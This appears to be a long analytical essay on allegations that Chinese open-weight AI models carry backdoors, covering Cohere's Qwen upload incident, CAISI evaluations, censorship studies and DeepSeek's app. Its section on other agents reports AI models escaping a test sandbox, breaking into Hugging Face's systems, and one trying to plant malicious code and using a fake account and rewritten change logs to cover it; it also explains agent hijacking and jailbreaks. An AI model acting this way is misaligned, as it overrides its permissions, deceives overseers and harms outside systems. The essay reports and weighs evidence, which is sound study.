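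Independent reviewers reached similar conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic of Cohere's report went through the released traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, found no evidence in a separate inquiry that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data. According to Le Recul, Vals AI did find related behaviour in Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that is much easier to run on a personal computer. That model would be a good place to look for the cause, since the two models may have shared some practice tasks.

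Cohere competes with Alibaba, and its post promoted its own products. The post also asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. This doesn't make the trace false, and Cohere released it when developers asked for more evidence. But Cohere's interests are a reason to check what it left out, and Franzen found no equivalent results from Cohere for its own models or for those of Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

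Alibaba could probably explain more of the case than anyone else, because it could search its practice tasks for similar uploads and check whether the bucket ever existed. As of October 31, Le Recul had found no public response from the company to questions from The Register or VentureBeat.

### Other agents that have acted without permission

Several other agents have taken actions nobody asked for, some of them more serious than the Qwen upload. In one of those, a research agent that an Alibaba-linked team was training opened an unrequested connection to an outside system. Because this happened during training, it put the developers' own systems at risk, which a plot against foreign customers would not explain.

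Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test sandbox in the summer of 2026. It did not then try to hack anything, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026). Semafor cautions that this may not make Kimi safer than other models, because the answers to its test were freely available on the internet and it did not need to break into anything to find them.

American models have gone further. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which logged about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the break-in.

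The Hacker News reported in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours during a test trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When someone challenged it, the model used a fake account to defend itself and rewrote the project's record of changes. This attempt was much more elaborate than a single failed upload, and it had targets outside the test.

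If models from several companies and two countries take unsanctioned actions like these, finding one is not enough to suggest a backdoor. Investigators need something that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce, such as a trigger that reliably causes uploads to one working address.

However, uploading a placeholder to Beijing did nothing to help Qwen write its detection rule, whereas an agent that escapes a sandbox to find the answers to its test is working towards a goal. The other incidents show that agents often exceed their permissions, but they do not explain why Qwen produced that particular command. That explanation has to come from Qwen's own training.

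They also don't show how Qwen compares with other models. To find out, researchers could run the same CTI-REALM tasks on Chinese, American and Canadian models, with the same tools and the same blocked network, and record every attempted connection. If training habits are the cause, models trained on Amazon's or Google's cloud should occasionally try to connect to addresses there. If only Qwen models attempted uploads, Alibaba would have more to explain, though its practice tasks might still be the cause.

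## What government tests and app inspections have established

Since 2025, government testers have examined the weights of several Chinese models, mostly to find out how capable the models are and how easily people can misuse them. Over the same period, security companies and data-protection regulators inspected DeepSeek's hosted service, including its app, website and servers. A finding about the weights rarely applies to the hosted service, or vice versa.

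### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service.

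The most widely quoted result came from a test of agent hijacking, in which an agent working on an ordinary task, such as handling email, reads material that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent drops its task and follows them. Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to do this than the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

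Ticong reports that in tests of one attack, a DeepSeek agent tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. The ratio is about nine, but it depends heavily on the smaller number and would fall to about six if the American rate were 6%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email should pay more attention to the 37% than to the ratio.

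CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the model's safety rules. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. For V3.1, the rates were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Ticong, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The gap was therefore much larger in Chinese than in English.

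CAISI did not report searching for backdoors. Its performance tests could have exposed one only if a question happened to contain the trigger. NIST had experience running backdoor detectors in the TrojAI programme, but those detectors had hardly been tried on models as large as DeepSeek's.

### Objections to the comparison and the framing

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI had set out to measure DeepSeek or to discourage its use.

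In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who discloses that he makes models with their safety rules removed, called CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". He complained that it counted downloads of the weights while warning about national security, which blurred the difference between running a model at home and sending data to a server in China. He also objected that CAISI used private tests that nobody else can repeat, and that it looked for Chinese bias in American models but not for American bias.

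The political test measures agreement only with Beijing's positions. It can show that DeepSeek's models repeat those positions more often than American models do, but it cannot show that American models are neutral. Keeping test questions private also has a drawback, but if the questions are public, a developer can train a model on them and raise its score without making it any better.

Hartford was wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because gpt-oss is one. But a single American open-weight model is a limited comparison. If Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models had been just as easy to hijack, a weakness common to open-weight models, or how much each developer spends on safety training, would have been a better explanation than DeepSeek's Chinese origin.

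Others questioned CAISI's choice of models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the tests left out DeepSeek V3.2, but that model had come out the same week, so CAISI could hardly have included it. The absence of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is harder to excuse. Hansen's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) noted that Grok had a record of producing misinformation and hateful text. Including it might have made the American average look worse.

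### Why an easily hijacked model is not a backdoored one

CAISI's definition of agent hijacking does not limit who the attacker can be, so it covers a criminal as well as a Chinese spy. The attacker needs no secret key or help from DeepSeek. For example, a criminal could obtain login codes by sending an email that causes an agent to forward them.

A backdoor gives an advantage to whoever knows its trigger, unlike a general tendency to follow instructions from almost anyone. That tendency is also easy to find because many different wordings exploit it. Developers usually reduce it by training the model to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. A developer that does less of this training will release a more vulnerable model, even if it intends no harm.

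American models have the same kind of weakness. CAISI ran its earlier hijacking experiments on agents powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted such attacks.

The weakness still matters for national security. An intelligence agency that wanted to steal files from a company's AI agent could send it a carefully worded document, which would take less effort than planting a backdoor and be much easier to deny. But whoever the attacker is, the remedy is to limit what the agent can reach and to require a person's approval for risky actions.

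### Later evaluations of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM

CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models, but it has not repeated the full set of security tests on each. The table shows what it reported.

| Models | Published | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaking | Political answers | Search for backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
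| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | No | No | No |

The GLM-5.2 results are the most useful for judging whether findings about DeepSeek apply to other Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. They chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever had worked best in a separate trial. No attack they used hijacked GLM-5.2.

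The testers then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Even so, the 2025 results don't support the general claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack.

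GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to help build working attacks on software when the request did not sound malicious, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run around them, and the Chinese models without any. Customers would get the same setups from an American service and from self-hosted Chinese weights, so the tests fairly compare those two choices, though they are a less fair comparison of the models themselves.

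The two other evaluations from 2026 were narrower. CAISI (2026) measured only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This raises concerns about what hackers could do with Kimi K3, but it does not show whether Moonshot has planted anything that would harm the model's own users.

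The later evaluations also weaken the charge that CAISI publishes only bad news about China. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and said it had fixed its list of tests before seeing the results.

The government may know more than it has published. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) also noted that a new executive order had set up a classified process for testing the hacking ability of advanced models. CAISI published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results the following month, so any halt was incomplete. If an agency has secretly searched a Chinese model for triggers, outsiders cannot assess the result.

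### How researchers measure censorship

The political behaviour of Chinese models is much better documented than any of their other alleged behaviours. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades or deflects the question.

Refusals are easier to count, but the counts need a baseline for comparison because some models refuse anything that sounds political. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests about China with requests about other countries. The table shows the share of requests that each Chinese model explicitly refused in English.

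| Model | Requests about China | Requests about foreign countries | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 |

Of the four, DeepSeek treats China most differently from other countries. Much of Doubao's behaviour is general caution, though it would look like the most censored if the foreign requests were left out. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only a few dozen requests in each group, and are far larger than the differences of 8 to 11 percentage points in the coding tests by CrowdStrike and Hirundo.

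CAISI measured slant in Kimi K2 Thinking by comparing its answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. On average, the answers agreed with about 26% of the points when the model was tested in Chinese, 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A company that tested the model only in English could easily miss most of the slant.

Another method is to compare a model's answer with its reasoning trace. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek often produced sensitive material in its traces, then left it out of its final answers or reworded it.

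According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, one study found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism, where readers are unlikely to expect them. A tourist given the official account of a region's history may not notice the slant. Slanted answers like these are hidden behaviour in a way that most refusals are not.

### Why the censorship is in the weights

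DeepSeek's hosted app has a layer of censorship that the downloaded model lacks. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes the app deleting its own answers to sensitive questions. A language model cannot delete text it has already produced, so separate software must delete the answers.

The censorship persists when people run the weights on their own machines, so that software cannot be the only cause. CAISI found the slanted answers in weights it ran itself, and CEIAS reports that another study, *R1dacted*, found censorship in local copies of DeepSeek-R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also reports the behaviour in several languages and in smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

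Chinese rules explain much of this. Regulations that took effect in 2023 require public AI services in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to subvert the state. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A model that has to answer questions about Chinese history without giving a forbidden answer will tend to give an approved one.

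The regulations do not cover services offered only abroad. A developer could train a separate, uncensored model for foreigners, but it is cheaper to publish the one it already has. Foreign users may therefore be getting censorship meant for people in China. Some of the censorship may also serve Beijing's aim of influencing opinion abroad. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, documents that aim from official statements. It also reports that some Qwen models gave slanted answers in English that they did not give in Chinese, which is hard to explain if the training was meant only for a domestic audience.

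This evidence partly supports the backdoor allegation and partly weakens it. It shows that Chinese developers train models to behave differently on certain subjects when the state requires it, and that they publish the resulting weights. Outsiders noticed almost immediately, but the censored subjects were easy to guess, which would not be true of a secret trigger.

### How far further training removes it

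Soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out, developers published "abliterated" copies of it, made by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. An abliterated model answers more questions, but its answers still come from the same training. Colville and colleagues of the China Media Project found that such models still gave answers shaped by official guidance.

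They then tested models from ten companies, including models that other developers had built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of this guidance. Their study is qualitative and gives examples more than rates, so this finding could apply to a model that slants one answer in a hundred or one that slants half of them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the research.

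In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove censorship, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that the new model answered its test questions without censorship and reasoned as well as the original. Since Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test, its results do not show how the model handles other topics.

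In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and expected it to inherit some of DeepSeek's censorship. CTGT asked both models 152 sensitive questions about China, each paired with a similar question about something else, and used models from four American companies to judge the answers. The new model had not inherited the censorship. For example, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

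CTGT's result seems to contradict the finding that R1's censorship passed to its distilled models. The training examples may explain the difference, because CTGT built its student model for financial reasoning, and a model trained on few political answers has little opportunity to copy them. The student's earlier training probably matters too. CTGT tested only one teacher and one student and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer, so other companies can't assume that their own distilled models are free of it.

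Jailbreaks can also overcome refusals without any training. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that they got answers to about 75% of the English requests that the Chinese models had refused, and about 41% of those that the American models had refused. Rates for individual American models ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81% for the older GPT-4o, which was higher than Qwen's rate.

Refusals are fairly easy to remove, but slant is harder because someone has to notice it first. Developers who build on a Chinese model can test for both, at least on subjects they know are sensitive.

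### What inspectors found in DeepSeek's app and servers

DeepSeek's app became very popular in January 2025, and security researchers began inspecting it within days. DeepSeek's privacy policy already stated that it stored users' data on servers in China. The researchers wanted to know how well DeepSeek protected the data and who else received it.

On January 29, the cloud security company Wiz reported that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to anyone on the internet, without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek secured the database within about an hour of hearing from Wiz. The database was so easy to find that Wiz suspected others had found it too, but Wiz did not show that anyone had. Carelessness is the obvious explanation, since anyone collecting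 chats for Chinese intelligence would have little reason to leave them open to other countries' intelligence services.

A week later, the Associated Press reported that Feroot Security, a Canadian company, had found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's website login page that could connect to China Mobile's systems. American regulators had barred China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, from the US market. Independent experts examined the page for the news agency and confirmed that the code was there.

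Neither Feroot nor those experts saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule out that it happened for other users. The claim that China Mobile was receiving Americans' details is therefore an inference from code that could have sent them. The code also has a plausible innocent purpose, since Chinese phone companies offer services that confirm customers' identities when they log in to apps.

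NowSecure, an American company that tests phone apps, examined the iPhone version in February. The app had switched off an Apple protection that forces apps to encrypt their connections, and it sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so anyone on the same network could have intercepted it. It encrypted other data with an outdated method and a key built into the app, so anyone who extracted the key could decode that data. NowSecure also saw the app sending data to Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. The company observed these behaviors directly, but the claim that the Chinese government could obtain the data is an inference from Chinese law.

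### What the regulators decided

Italy's data-protection authority acted first. It asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, for what purpose, and whether it kept the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and, on January 30, 2025, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. It based the order on DeepSeek's failure to explain its data practices, and had not examined the app's code or the model.

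South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated DeepSeek in more depth. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads and admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law. In April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent. The data sent to one of these companies, Volcano Engine, included the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience.

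The commission's finding is the strongest public evidence that DeepSeek passed the content of users' conversations to another Chinese company. The commission did not report that any state agency had received that content.

In response to the investigation, DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on April 10, and the commission told it to delete those it had already sent. DeepSeek also gave users a way to keep their prompts out of its training data and published a privacy policy in Korean. The app returned to South Korean app stores at the end of April.

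### Why these findings do not apply to downloaded weights

The open database, the login page and the iPhone app are separate from the model, so someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets none of them. Fixing every fault in the app would not change the model.

Hartford suggests a simple check, which is to run the weights locally and monitor the network to confirm that no data leaves. This is a good answer to the claim that the weights themselves send data to China. But it would not detect censorship or a secret trigger, and its result would not hold for an agent with network access, as the Qwen model's attempted upload in Cohere's sandbox showed.

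### The findings set against the five claims

In the table, "suggested" means that some evidence supports a claim but other explanations are possible, and "untested" means that nobody has published a test that could settle the claim.

| Claim | Status | Evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service sends users' data to China | Established for DeepSeek, but whether state agencies receive the data is untested | DeepSeek's privacy policy, NowSecure's inspection and the South Korean investigation | The app and website in 2025, not self-hosted weights |
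| The models are easy to manipulate | Established for DeepSeek's 2025 models | CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak tests; GLM-5.2 did much better | Weights, and any agent built on them |
| The models censor or slant answers | Established | Refusal counts, CAISI's narrative scores and tests of local copies | Weights, with extra filters in DeepSeek's app |
| The models serve some users worse | Suggested | Coding tests by CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo, with no independent replication | Weights of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder |
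| Someone planted a secret trigger | Untested in the leading models | CAISI reported no search for one, and Cohere's single upload attempt looks more like a training artefact | Weights |

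## How warnings are worded, sourced and repeated

Officials' warnings about Chinese AI appear mainly in three American documents: a House report on DeepSeek from April 2025, an advisory by three security agencies from September 2026, and a joint report by two House committees from November 2026. Most people know these documents only from press releases and headlines, which are often worded with more certainty than the originals.

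### The 2025 report on DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security in a report released on April 16, 2025. The committee was surer of some accusations than others. It stated as fact that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China and that DeepSeek manipulates answers to suit the Communist Party. It called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, and wrote that the company "appears" to use advanced Nvidia chips. It did not allege that anyone had planted a secret trigger in the weights.

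DeepSeek's privacy policy is enough to show that the data goes to China, but the committee made further claims about the phone company China Mobile. DeepSeek's login page contained code that could connect to China Mobile's systems, though the experts who examined it saw no data go there. The committee wrote that the "extent" of the transmission was unconfirmed, which implies that there was some. A paragraph later, it wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data passes through networks the Chinese government controls, and then called it "evident" that the website and app were a channel for foreign intelligence gathering. Between the first statement and the last, it had added only China Mobile's history with American regulators and the app's poor encryption, neither of which shows that an intelligence agency received anything.

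The report's footnotes mostly cite other people's work. The China Mobile claim comes from news reports. The figure that DeepSeek censors sensitive topics 85% of the time comes from a blog post by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools. The number of chips is an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. For distillation, the committee relied partly on a letter from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, and quoted the letter but did not publish it. Some of these sources are good, but people who later cited the report credited Congress with what journalists and companies had found.

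### From the report to the newspapers

The table compares the report with the committee's own press release and with an article that The Washington Times (2025) published the next day.

| | Users' data | Distillation | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's report | Goes "to the PRC" | "Highly likely" | DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands |
| House Select Committee on China, press release | Goes "to the Chinese Communist Party" | DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" | The report "highlights reporting" about them |
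| The Washington Times | "Covertly funneled to the ruling party" | Trained on "material obtained illegally", according to the report | House investigators "discovered" them |

The committee dropped "highly likely" when it wrote the press release. It also named the ruling party instead of the country, although data being on a server in China is not the same as a party official reading it. The newspaper then attributed the stronger wording to the report and combined two findings in one sentence, which made it seem that the party was using Americans' data to manipulate DeepSeek's answers. The committee had not alleged this.

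John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, went further in the press release, calling DeepSeek a weapon "designed to spy on Americans", according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. "Designed" is a claim about intent, but the report's evidence was about what the app collected and where the data went.

HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* kept "highly likely" but wrongly presented the claim that America's lead over China was only about three months as the report's "key assessment". In the report, this was a quotation from an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive", printed above the summary. CyberScoop was more careful, quoting the claim that the app "can function" as an intelligence asset and attributing it to the committee.

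### What the September 2026 advisory alleges

In the second document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions, in breach of the American developers' terms of use.

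The advisory's executive summary does not allege backdoors, sabotaged code or spying on users. It describes the victims as American AI developers, not Americans who run Qwen.

American agencies use joint cybersecurity advisories to warn about hackers and malware. In this one, they call the distillation "malicious", though they accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general. A manager who hears that the NSA has issued a cybersecurity advisory naming Alibaba could reasonably assume that the agency had found something dangerous in Alibaba's models.

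The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker accusation than saying the government directed them. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the writing standard for American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. If the three agencies used the word in that sense, they left a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know.

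Two months later, the two House chairmen wrote in the foreword to their joint report that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The agencies had said that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but the foreword left out the companies and the word "likely" and described the government as doing it. The committees kept the agencies' more careful wording in the finding on distillation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But the foreword is more quotable, and Smalley (2026) quoted its line about Beijing in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

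### The joint House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China spent seven months on their joint report. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers and security executives. In describing the inquiry, they don't mention testing any model themselves.

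The report's Finding 5 comes closest to alleging a backdoor. It warns that the risks are growing and that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The quoted claim would be true even if no Chinese developer had ever hidden anything, and it is equally true of American models. It is also impossible to disprove, because even a model that passes every test is consistent with it.

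Bot Mutiny describes two pieces of evidence for Finding 5, but it is based on a reading of roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. The full finding begins on page 29 and may cite more evidence.

One piece of research found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This description fits CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this.

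The other is an assessment by NIST and an American AI developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Training away its safeguards, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is alarming, but the danger comes from hackers who use the model and does not depend on anything hidden in it. Evaluators found this danger through testing, so it does not support the claim that tests may miss something.

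An example in the foreword from South Korea has a similar problem. Someone broke into several large banks there in the autumn of 2026, and according to the public reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning every Chinese model from the banks' own computers would not have stopped the attacker from using one against them.

The committees had better evidence for another claim, that Beijing wants other countries to depend on Chinese AI. They quote a State Council order to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described how cheap exports could bind foreign users to Chinese technology. In the headline of the press release (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026), this became a claim that China is trying to get American companies "addicted".

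The chairmen wrote in the foreword that replacing Chinese models "can take months of work". DoorDash had told them that it might need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. It also told them that it could move most other uses almost immediately, a statement that both Bot Mutiny and IANS reported.

Some of the strongest language came before the committees had gathered their evidence. In April, on the day the inquiry into whether there was a threat began, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) included a statement that the two companies' decisions to use Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". The committees' November report presented the companies as examples of a wider risk. In the pages it read, Bot Mutiny found no accusation that any of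 them had broken a law.

### What happened to Booz Allen's caveat

Booz Allen acknowledged that it had not seen the models insert backdoors and had no proof of intent. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news about harm from AI systems. *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, the monitor's entry on Booz Allen's study, leaves out both statements but mentions "sleeper agent" behaviour, a phrase that suggests a planted trigger.

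The monitor distinguishes hazards, which could cause harm, from incidents, which have caused it. It classifies the study as an incident. According to the entry, attackers "could" exploit the flawed code, and this "constitutes harm to property and communities" through "cybersecurity breaches and data theft". But the models wrote the code for a test, and Booz Allen had not reported that anyone used it or stole data.

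The entry also contains factual errors. It lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that wrote significantly more vulnerable code for the US government, although Kimi was the one Chinese model whose score did not change. DeepSeek and MiniMax are on the same list, though one of their scores rose by only 5%. The entry's headline refers to "US users" in general, but the customers in the prompts were mock government customers.

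The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and asks people not to report it as the organisation's official view, but these caveats are easily left out when others repeat the claim. Writing that "the OECD has recorded" sabotage by Chinese models would give an intergovernmental body's authority to an AI-generated summary of news articles about a contractor's study.

Human writers dropped the caveat too. Luria treated the Booz Allen result as early evidence of backdoors, and in his post on Hirundo's test he wrote that some Chinese models "carry geopolitical triggers", a phrase that suggests somebody planted them. Arghire reported the same test for SecurityWeek under a headline that Qwen3-Coder "writes more hackable code when told it's for US contractor", which describes what Hirundo observed without implying a cause.

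### How an open question became a secret upload attempt

Cohere gave its October post on Qwen3.8 a mild title, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, and left open whether the upload attempt was deliberate or a training artefact. Reuters covered the post under the headline "Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test, rival Cohere says".

The word "secretly" implies that the model was hiding something. It probably comes from the contradiction between the model's reasoning trace and its commands. Reuters reported that, according to Cohere, the model's reasoning "indicated it would not do such a thing", which suggests that the model had considered an upload and ruled it out. According to Le Recul, the model wrote only that it would use no tools, and its muddled trace seems to show confusion rather than an attempt to hide anything.

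The rest of the article was careful. It named Cohere as a competitor, stated that the sandbox had blocked the attempt, gave the rate of fewer than one in 100,000 actions and ended its account of the test with Cohere's uncertainty about the cause. People who saw only the headline read that a Chinese model had secretly tried to reach a server in Beijing and did not learn that the question was still open. Constantin's headline for the same story was just as short but attributed the claim, saying that Cohere says the model "tried to upload a file to Beijing".

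Other warnings were not based on a test, so they had no caveats for later reports to drop. In 2025, soon after Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, articles called it a possible Trojan horse without reporting any test of the model. The word "possible" makes such a claim nearly impossible to fault, since any model that writes code could hide flaws in that code. Booz Allen and Hirundo later found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for some American customers, but neither company showed that anyone had built this behavior in deliberately, as the term "Trojan horse" implies.

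### Claims that lose their source

CAISI found that agents based on one DeepSeek model, R1-0528, were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey an attacker. In June 2026, a report on Chinese AI by the think tank CNAS repeated the figure with a footnote, but used the present tense and referred to "DeepSeek-based agents" in general. Within a week, The Washington Times (2026) quoted the sentence and attributed it to the CNAS report without mentioning CAISI.

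By then, the model behind the figure was more than a year old. DeepSeek had since released V4 Pro, for which CAISI had published no hijacking results. Anyone who read both CAISI's announcement and the newspaper could also have thought that two organisations had measured the same thing.

The distillation allegation has a longer history of repetition. OpenAI told journalists and the House select committee that it had evidence against DeepSeek. The committee judged the allegation highly likely, citing OpenAI's letter. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, then cited both the news reports about OpenAI and the committee's conclusion. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026), who works at the institute, testified before the same committee and drew on a recent report he had written with colleagues. If it was the same report,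 the committee's expert witness was repeating its own conclusion to it.

A company, several newspapers, a congressional committee and a think tank had by then agreed about DeepSeek, though much of the evidence came from OpenAI. This doesn't make the allegation false. The committee had also met other American companies, and Google, Anthropic and xAI each reported distillation attacks on their own systems, which counts as separate evidence. When a claim is widely repeated, it helps to know how many people observed the thing themselves.

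### Speakers with something to sell

After a hearing in June 2025, the select committee sent written questions to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In one, it asked how urgent the threat was from models like DeepSeek-R1 "that lack safeguards", taking for granted that R1 had none. It introduced the question by writing that American models "like Claude consistently refuse those same requests". Claude is Anthropic's product, so a congressional committee was asking a company to assess its competitor. Clark (2025) answered with an assessment by Anthropic's testers.

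The committee's comparison was largely right. CAISI, which has no commercial interest, later found DeepSeek's R1-0528 much easier to jailbreak than the American models. A tester's commercial interest is a reason to look for a second measurement by someone who doesn't share that interest. Nobody has published a second measurement of Hirundo's result or Booz Allen's, and Check Point, which repeated part of Cohere's test, also sells security products.

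In the foreword to their November report, the House chairmen cite "an American frontier AI developer" for the claim that Zhipu's model is about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They don't name the company, so readers may not know which interests to discount for. Any such developer competes with Zhipu, though NIST's separate assessment makes the general point easier to accept.

China's defenders also have interests. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) that Chinese industry experts considered the House inquiry "politically driven" and a sign that America feared losing its lead in technology. The inquiry may have been politically driven, but the chairmen's motives have no bearing on whether a model contains a trigger, and the experts offered no test results.

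### Evidence the public cannot see

The November report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons for secrecy. If a source inside a Chinese company had described an order to alter a model, publishing the details could get that person arrested.

The classified annex is weak evidence of a backdoor for anyone who cannot read it, because its existence shows only that the committees had something secret to add. One of the public annexes covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and the classified one might just contain more detail on that subject. It could also contain an assessment that found no backdoor.

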